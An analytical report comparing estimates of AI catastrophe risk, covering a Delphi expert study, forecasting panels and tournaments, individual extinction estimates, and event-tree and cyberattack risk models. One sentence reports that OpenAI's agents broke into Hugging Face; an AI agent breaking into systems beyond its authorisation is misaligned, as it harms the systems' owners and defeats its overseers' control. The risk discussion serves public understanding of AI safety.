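Two risks not in the table also stayed above 10% with mitigations: environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Experts said this was because large models will keep needing electricity and the gains from automation will go to the people who own the systems. But only 34 people rated environmental harm, so its high ranking is less certain than that of dangerous capabilities, which 120 people rated.

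Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a large fall does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce, because a risk that starts at 21% has further to fall than one that starts at 8%. They kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid tying the experts to one set of policies, and accept that experts may have imagined different ones.

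Each expert, whatever their field, could name up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of the panel. Just over a quarter chose the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, about twice that share. It led concentration of power by at most nine people.

That lead also depends on how the risks are grouped. Large-scale disinformation and surveillance was chosen by 22.1% of experts, and the loss of a shared sense of what is true by 21.6%. Experts could choose both, so between 22.1% and 43.7% chose at least one. If the two had been a single category, it might well have come first. The weapons category, by contrast, already combines several dangers.

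Overreliance on AI shows the largest gap between concern and severity, ranking eighth among the top concerns but 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out.

The experts' comments give some support to the second explanation. One chose overreliance because people lose their critical judgement without noticing, the loss reinforces itself, and it is very hard to reverse. The severity scale mentions reversibility only for environmental damage. Another expert mentioned lawyers who had relied on cases invented by AI. Each such mistake could easily cost $10,000, which is minor on the scale. Someone can think, without contradiction, that overreliance will do limited damage by 2030 and that it is one of the most important problems to deal with before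 then.

### What counted as a catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, lists as its first finding that 18 of the 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. The study defined catastrophe much more broadly than the deaths of a million people, which is how a reader could easily interpret the term.

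An expert who rated inequality and unemployment called the question "severely flawed" and gave an example. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic even if AI had made society as a whole better off.

The question also did not specify whether the $100 billion had to come from one event or could accumulate over the five years. Several experts evidently assumed it could accumulate, because they wrote of a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. One of them thought that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. On this reading, a catastrophe would not require any new development. At the 2025 rate, losses from the cyber-enabled crime reported by the FBI would total about $100 billion over five years, although AI was involved in only some of that crime.

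Even within one category, experts had very different events in mind. For concentration of power, one described large companies driving AI start-ups out of business, and another noted that ten companies now make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would also fall in this category. The 18% therefore can't be read as the panel's estimate of the chance that someone uses AI to seize power.

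Saeri and colleagues concede much of this. They say experts may have imagined different routes to the threshold, the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. They chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparison. Even on the study's own figures, false information is not clearly above 10%, because its interval starts at 8.9%.

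In a comment on a forum post by a co-author of the study, Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo questioned whether AI had increased the dangers at all. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they changed little, AI might only be associated with the dangers because people are building it into nearly everything.

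Some of the experts' comments suggest he has a point. One thought the environmental risk was "already severe without AI". Another, writing about the loss of a shared reality, mentioned the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during COVID, all of which had causes other than AI. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference AI makes. This expert's example was a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so they miss out on transplants. How many deaths the formula caused depends on what doctors would have used instead.

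Grilo's objection is weaker for risks that depend on new abilities, such as AI systems that copy themselves or design weapons. Researchers could test the objection by asking a random half of the panel to rate the same harms from all causes, not just AI. If both halves gave similar answers, researchers could learn very little from the ratings about AI's own contribution.

The response format may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea how severe a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. This could partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. One of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk was not real, and the scale did not cover harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts because experts had trouble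 applying the scale to it, but it still counts towards the claim that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts put on catastrophe. It would be the same if all of them had put 21.5 points there, or if about one in five had put all 100 there and the rest none. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, on the project's own website, misleadingly describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although nobody had to choose a single level.

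The experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to assign to catastrophe. Because the figures are means, a few high answers could have pushed some risks above the threshold. One expert assigned 40% to catastrophe from governance failure.

### Who rated which risks

People tend to work on problems they think are serious, so experts who judge their own field may give it high ratings. The size of this effect probably differs between fields, so it could distort the ranking as well as make the probabilities too high. Different people rated each risk, so the gap between the ratings for dangerous capabilities and environmental harm is partly a difference between two groups of experts.

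However, each rater claimed to know about more than eight of the 24 risks on average. This reduces the concern that raters favored a single field, but it also suggests that some of them knew certain risks only slightly.

Self-selection is a further problem, because someone who volunteers for a long survey about AI risk is probably more worried than the average expert. The team could track 826 people whom it had invited directly or other participants had nominated, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through a public form or professional networks. The panel was also 68% male, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

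Many of the experts are co-authors of the paper, though Saeri and colleagues say nobody with a competing interest helped to design the study or analyse its results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the results.

The authors answer the general complaint that specialists exaggerate by saying that they needed people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, which general forecasters lack the knowledge to do. This is a good reason to take the ranking seriously but a weaker defence of the probabilities. The authors themselves note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

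The ratings also predate the events of 2026. One expert thought it conservative to expect that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. Six months after the last round, METR estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, though only for a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the panel had answered. Nobody has repeated the survey to see whether such events changed the experts' minds.

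### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The chances of catastrophe for the five risks in the table add up to 89.9%. That would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two of them could happen together. If the five were independent, the chance would be

1 − (0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872) ≈ 63%

If the same events accounted for all five figures, it could be as low as 21.5%.

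The risks overlap a lot. Suppose a company skips a safety test to release its model before a competitor, no regulator requires the test, and terrorists use the model to make a virus that kills two million people. This outbreak would count under weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, competition, and governance failure.

Experts handled the overlap differently. One gave governance failure 40% because it causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe releases. Another rated lack of transparency low because its harms belonged under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce very different numbers for the same beliefs.

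The paper is inconsistent about whether its 24 categories overlap. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues say they designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, which was important for the study's design, but in a note in the main text they rightly acknowledge that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice. They also warn that they did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe and that the different catastrophes are probably correlated.

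IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* begins by reporting that the panel found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. The panel didn't estimate the overall risk of catastrophe from AI, but IDM's statement is defensible because that risk can't be lower than the risk from dangerous capabilities alone. The ratings therefore imply an overall risk of at least 21.5%, on the study's broad definition of catastrophe.

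### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. AI users and people affected by AI decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the affected people had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose models had responsibility ratings of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

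The experts agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, among other conditions, at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. By this standard, the experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They also rated 14 sectors of the economy and found information, finance and national security the most exposed.

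A few experts objected to putting so much responsibility on developers and regulators. One compared AI to knives, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers more than users for knife crime, manufacturers would sell only blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. Another thought a regulator is responsible for AI harm only in the way a judge is responsible for crime, by holding other people to account.

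The knife comparison works fairly well for fraud or plagiarism, where a court can punish the user and the damage is limited, but badly for a catastrophe, because no user could compensate a million victims and punishment would come too late to help them. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that, for the most severe risks, measures taken by users would come too late or be too small, whereas a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once.

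But competition discourages developers from adding such safeguards voluntarily, so the authors want governments to change the incentives through regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. The authors did not ask the experts how effective or expensive any particular measure would be, so the study can't show which would work.

### Whether a 10% risk is intolerable

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and would probably require measures to reduce it. They cite American dam safety guidelines as examples. An article from MIT's Sloan business school describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

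If a catastrophe means a million or more deaths, the argument is very strong. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or an average of at least 20,000 deaths a year. Even if the experts' estimate were ten times too high, the average would still be at least 2,000, and a regulator would be unlikely to approve a dam with that risk.

If a catastrophe means a loss of $100 billion, the same 10% comes to an average of $2 billion a year. That is about a tenth of the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025, which people accept rather than shut down the internet. Because the study treats both outcomes as equally severe, its 10% threshold can't distinguish risks like the dam from risks like the internet.

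Another weakness of the comparison with dams is that engineers can inspect a dam and study how similar ones have failed, while the panel's figures, as the authors say, summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real frequencies. The argument is therefore most convincing for weapons and cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities, where a catastrophe could well mean mass death and even a much lower probability would be alarming. It is least convincing for unemployment, where losses could pass $100 billion without anyone dying.

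## Forecasting panels and the probabilities they give

The specialists in the Delphi study had no track record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting panels ask both subject experts and superforecasters precisely worded questions with deadlines, so that researchers can eventually check who was right. The panels' probabilities are far lower than the Delphi study's, but much of the gap comes from differences in the questions.

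### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the American public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

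Panellists answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

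The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

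Neither row is an overall forecast, which would also require a probability for each scenario. In an earlier wave, the experts' average answers were 23% for a similar rapid scenario and 28% for a slow one, leaving 49% for something in between. If those were probabilities, and the risk in the middle scenario were between 1% and 5%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be between 1.9% and 3.9%.

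But the earlier question asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this is different from asking how likely each scenario is. Someone who is certain that progress will be rapid, but expects a third of the panel to deny it, should answer 67% for the rapid scenario. The institute has since corrected its wording and says the main findings still hold.

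If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. The share therefore depends partly on how catastrophes are classified, since a nuclear war that began with a false warning from an AI system could count as an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

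The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, with transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This order fits the low threshold, since a faulty control system could easily kill 50 people but could hardly kill 800 million. Deliberate weaponisation might well rank higher if the question were about mass death.

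### Backsliding, cybercrime and benefits

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Experts and superforecasters expect about the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who expected more democratic backsliding argued that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

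The panel also forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Even with slow progress, losses would more than double in six years. Many respondents thought deepfakes and personalised messages would drive the increase, so the figures are mainly a forecast of fraud and provide little evidence about attacks on power grids.

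The institute followed this wave with one on the benefits of AI. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that difference grew steadily from zero in 2030, rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths by 2050.

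Rapid progress also adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that is 32 million additional expected deaths. On these figures the added danger outweighs this benefit, but the benefit covers only three diseases, a small part of what better medicine could treat, and a small change in the four-point figure would change the result by millions of deaths.

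### Why the panel and the Delphi study seem to disagree

Experts on the panel gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031. If the experts were assuming that the event happens before 2051, the overall chance is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. Otherwise, it is 25%.

The institute's wording allows either reading, but 16% fits the other answers better. The same experts gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a 31% chance overall by that year. If the chance by 2031 were already 25%, it would rise by only six percentage points over the next four years, and nobody seems to have predicted such a sudden drop in danger. Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

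The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% probability by 2030, which is higher than LEAP's figure. LEAP's figure should be higher, because its question covered every kind of AI-driven event and its threshold was 50 deaths, which an event that kills a million people would also meet.

This is partly because LEAP asked about a single event, while some Delphi experts added up losses over five years. If losses rise evenly between the years in the table, reported cybercrime would cost about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 with slow progress and $240 billion with rapid progress. Either total would exceed the Delphi study's $100 billion.

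The Delphi scale also included harms that LEAP did not count. Under the definitions MIT FutureTech gave the experts, a total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust is catastrophic even if nobody dies, but an authoritarian takeover of a single country is only "severe". LEAP's experts thought it 25% likely that two more large democracies would fail by 2040 in the rapid scenario. That could happen without meeting the Delphi definition of catastrophe. The Delphi panel's 18% for concentration of power by 2030 therefore probably reflects the financial threshold more than fears of global democratic collapse.

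The two studies made different assumptions about government action. The Delphi estimate was 21.5% assuming no new measures against AI risks, and 12% assuming practical ones. LEAP's question about the smaller event had no such condition, and its forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

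The Delphi study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean probability given for extinction was more than three times the median, and a few very worried experts could have raised the Delphi means in a similar way.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences could explain. LEAP's figures fall from about 16% for 50 deaths to between 0.08% (slow scenario) and 1% (rapid scenario) for about 800 million. If the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll grows tenfold, a disaster with a million deaths has a probability of about 0.7% in the slow scenario and 3% in the rapid one. The Delphi figure of 21.5% is 7 to 32 times as high. The Delphi figure with mitigations is 12%, and dividing that by the AI Impacts ratio of mean to median gives about 4%. This is close to the estimate for LEAP's rapid scenario but still five or six times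 the estimate for its slow one.

The remaining gap could come from the intangible and accumulated harms or from who was on each panel, and the calculation can't separate these causes. The ratio of mean to median is the weakest part of the calculation, but anyone could replace it using the public Delphi data. Finding out how many experts had deaths in mind would take a new survey.

Saeri and colleagues say their figures are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. The difference from forecasting tournaments is much larger. They quote tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and their own figure of 21.5% is more than 60 times the top of that range. They attribute the difference to the tournaments' higher threshold of 800 million deaths, which probably explains most of it.

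### The 2022 tournament

Those lower estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

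Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
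| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2030, the experts' probability of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters', although both groups answered the same question. The choice of panel could therefore easily explain the remaining difference between LEAP and the Delphi study.

The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the experts and superforecasters differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. One argument that teams in the tournament recorded against extinction from AI was that an AI system would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places.

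Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't change either side's views much. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass anyone who was wrong. The most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

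Participants gave more ordinary reasons. Experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they began to debate, and replies to a comment could take over a week. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction from AI is a common worry. The Forecasting Research Institute later held a much smaller exchange between 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk from AI, but this also failed to close the gap. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

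### How the forecasts have scored

When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests of AI systems (mathematics problems, general knowledge and understanding long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

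| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with similar results. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from machine learning researchers and superforecasters from 2021 to 2023, and both groups guessed too low. The researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

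Two of the tournament's results are reasons to be cautious about concluding that the experts are probably right about extinction too. Experts did no better than superforecasters across all 38 questions, partly because they were even more overoptimistic about clean energy. The accuracy of people's short-run forecasts was also unrelated to how worried they were about long-run risks.

A survey after the tournament also suggests that the two groups disagree about more than the speed of progress. It asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the question with this assumption covered extinction from any cause, but the shared assumption reduced the gap between the groups only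 from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement seems to be about questions that test scores can't settle, such as what these systems would do and whether people could stop them.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still showed no advantage over continuing the trend, a rule that offers little help in forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

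### AI-enabled biological risk

The tournament left engineered pathogens out of its main questions because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In the survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance that a natural one would.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the study appeared. The experts' estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and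 screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

An annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, and 0.4% to about 2%. An epidemic of that size would probably cost more than $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, which also covers war and hacking, is therefore closer to this study's estimates than it first appears.

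The 1.5% may be too high because it depends on a written test. In a later trial by Hong and colleagues, AI helped novices much less in the laboratory than written tests had suggested. The gap between 1.5% and 0.4% is more useful, since it shows that experts thought two fairly ordinary safeguards could remove most of the added danger. They could be wrong, but a government can test a screening system much more easily than a probability of extinction.

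### Individual estimates

Individual researchers often give much higher probabilities than panels do. Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% within ten years, and Irving's is about 50%.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2050 | 0.03% |
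| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2050 | 1.1% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | Within 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within 10 years | More than 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | Not reported | About 50% |

Hinton's range is about 9 to 18 times the experts' median for roughly the same period. Hubinger's estimate is at least nine times that median, even though it covers a much shorter period.

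These three are less isolated than the table suggests, since a quarter of the researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% or more. Journalists also have more reason to quote someone who estimates 50% than someone who estimates 1%.

Hubinger works with systems that most of the tournament's experts have never used, so he may know something they don't. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar claim about his colleagues when he resigned in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. The newspaper also reports the cynical explanation that people at the largest companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That hardly fits Coxon, who quit and accused the leading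 companies of recklessness.

These three figures could be sincere and still be inaccurate. None comes with a calculation that others could check, and in the tournament, combining many forecasts worked better than relying on one person's. The figures are good evidence that informed people take extinction seriously, but they are a poor reason to replace a panel's estimate of 1% with 10%.

### Whether anyone knows enough to give a number

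Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and an engineer can calculate from physics how much weight a bridge will bear, but forecasters of extinction from AI have no earlier cases to count and no tested theory of how it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider these probabilities guesses that seem better founded than they are because they are expressed as numbers.

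A good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem, because forecasters who exaggerate small risks are very hard to catch. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each of them 0.01%. Even if the first forecaster is right and the disasters are independent, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens, in which case the second forecaster would score slightly better.

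The tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor in another way. People who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing more about AI is no obvious reason to worry more about nuclear war, so general pessimism or optimism probably explains some of the answers.

It also isn't clear what the special knowledge would be. Skill at building AI systems may not be enough, since many of the machine learning researchers surveyed in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

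Defenders of forecasting can reply that a government has to act on some view of the risk, whether or not it writes down a number. An official who decides not to require a safety test has in effect judged that the danger is too small to justify the test. A stated probability at least lets other people challenge that judgement.

Researchers can also ask forecasters about earlier developments whose outcomes will soon be known. LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime, for example, will start to be testable when the FBI publishes its figures for 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking who is accurate on such questions, but calls extending these methods to distant events an open problem. The tournament has so far found no link between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their forecasts of distant events.

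Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against any precise probability of extinction, including very low ones. Justifying the superforecasters' one in a million by 2030 takes as much knowledge as justifying Hubinger's 10%. The objection is much weaker against LEAP's 62% probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, because people have long experience of software failures, cyberattacks and industrial accidents on that scale.

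Some decisions don't require agreement on the probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity's survival, experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI.

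## Risk models built step by step

When people give a single probability for a whole catastrophe, it is hard to see where they disagree. A risk model has a separate estimate for each step on the pathway to catastrophe, so two people who reach different totals can see which steps they disagree on.

Nuclear engineers have worked this way for half a century. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the first systematic use of probability in reactor safety was in WASH-1400, a study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from nuclear power, aviation, finance and biological laboratories. They urged AI companies to learn from these industries, but thought the techniques would certainly not be enough to assess catastrophic risks.

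### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with an event that might lead to harm and branches forward at each step. Analysts enter how often the starting event happens and how likely each branch is, then calculate the probability of every possible outcome, including harmless ones.

Suppose criminals try to attack a country's power companies 1,000 times a year, and an attempt causes a blackout only if it gets through five stages.

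| Stage | Success rate | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | 0.5 | 500 |
| Gain an administrator's rights | 0.2 | 100 |
| Reach the computers that control the grid | 0.3 | 30 |
| Take control of them unnoticed | 0.1 | 3 |
| Cause a blackout | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The expected number of blackouts is 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. Each attempt has a 0.00015 chance of success, so the chance of at least one blackout in a year is

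1 − (1 − 0.00015)^1000 ≈ 14%

If AI doubles any two of the five rates, each attempt becomes four times as likely to succeed. The expected number of blackouts rises to 0.6, and the chance of at least one rises to 45%. That chance only about triples, rather than quadrupling, because some years would have two or more blackouts.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting with the harm and tracing back to its possible causes, which are joined with "and" or "or". For example, a hospital loses power if the mains fail and its backup also fails, and the backup fails if the generator doesn't start or the fuel runs out. If the generator has a 5% chance of not starting and the fuel has a 4% chance of running out, the backup fails 8.8% of the time (5% plus 4%, minus the 0.2% of cases in which both happen). If the mains have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the hospital has a 0.88%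 chance of losing power that year. The tree also shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the harm.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with an arrow from each fact to the facts it influences. Analysts have to estimate how likely each fact is for every combination of the facts that influence it, and there can be many combinations. They can then calculate the probability of the harm and see how it changes when they learn that one of the facts is true.

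### Linked stages and better defences

Multiplying the five rates is correct only if each is the success rate among attempts that reached that stage. Suppose the analysts had instead averaged the last two rates over all attackers, and that the best tenth of attackers always pass the fourth stage and pass the fifth half the time, while nobody else passes either. The averages would still be 0.1 and 0.05. But if everyone does equally well at the first three stages, three of the 30 attempts that reach the fourth stage come from the best attackers, and on average 1.5 of them cause a blackout, which is ten times the original estimate.

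Attempts can also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the power companies use control software with the same serious flaw. If the flaw exists, everyone who reaches the last stage succeeds, and if it doesn't, nobody does. The expected number of blackouts is still 0.15, but the chance of at least one falls to just under 5%. If any blackouts happen, though, there will be about three on average, which is a greater catastrophic risk because several blackouts together are harder to recover from than one. A Bayesian network can represent the flaw as a single fact that influences every attempt. After one blackout, the probability of the flaw would jump from 5% to 100%, and engineers would know to expect more blackouts.

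Because the rates are multiplied, defenders can lower the expected number of blackouts by reducing any one of them. If they halve one rate after AI has doubled two of the rates, the expected number falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Case | Expected blackouts a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.15 | 14% |
| AI doubles two rates | 0.6 | 45% |
| AI doubles two rates, defenders halve one | 0.3 | 26% |
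| No help from AI, only the best attackers pass the last two stages | 1.5 | 78% |
| No help from AI, success depends on one shared flaw | 0.15 | 5% |

The dependence between stages affects the result here more than AI does. An analyst who got the five averages right but ignored how the stages were linked could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Nine models of cyberattack

A team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built some of the first such models for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of a large electricity company by state hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Because the stages of an attack are linked, the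 team asked for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before.

Their model of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money, shows where such numbers come from. The team started with an assumed 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, and estimated that about 200 of these were teams of around ten people. It then kept only the teams that target companies with 75 to 250 employees, both steal and lock data, and break in through unpatched software. That left about 10. For the number of attempts per team, the researchers had three rough estimates of 150, 350 and 400 a year, and they settled on 200. They put the chance of success at 6.4% and the damage at about $0.8 million. Without AI, the expected damage is therefore

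10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team thought there were plausibly 1 to 40 such groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts. With the other two inputs fixed, the lowest values give about $4 million a year and the highest about $1 billion. The two inputs are unlikely to both be at their lowest or highest, so the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

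In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Unreliable AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues think the fall was partly an artefact. The estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than those without it, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average.

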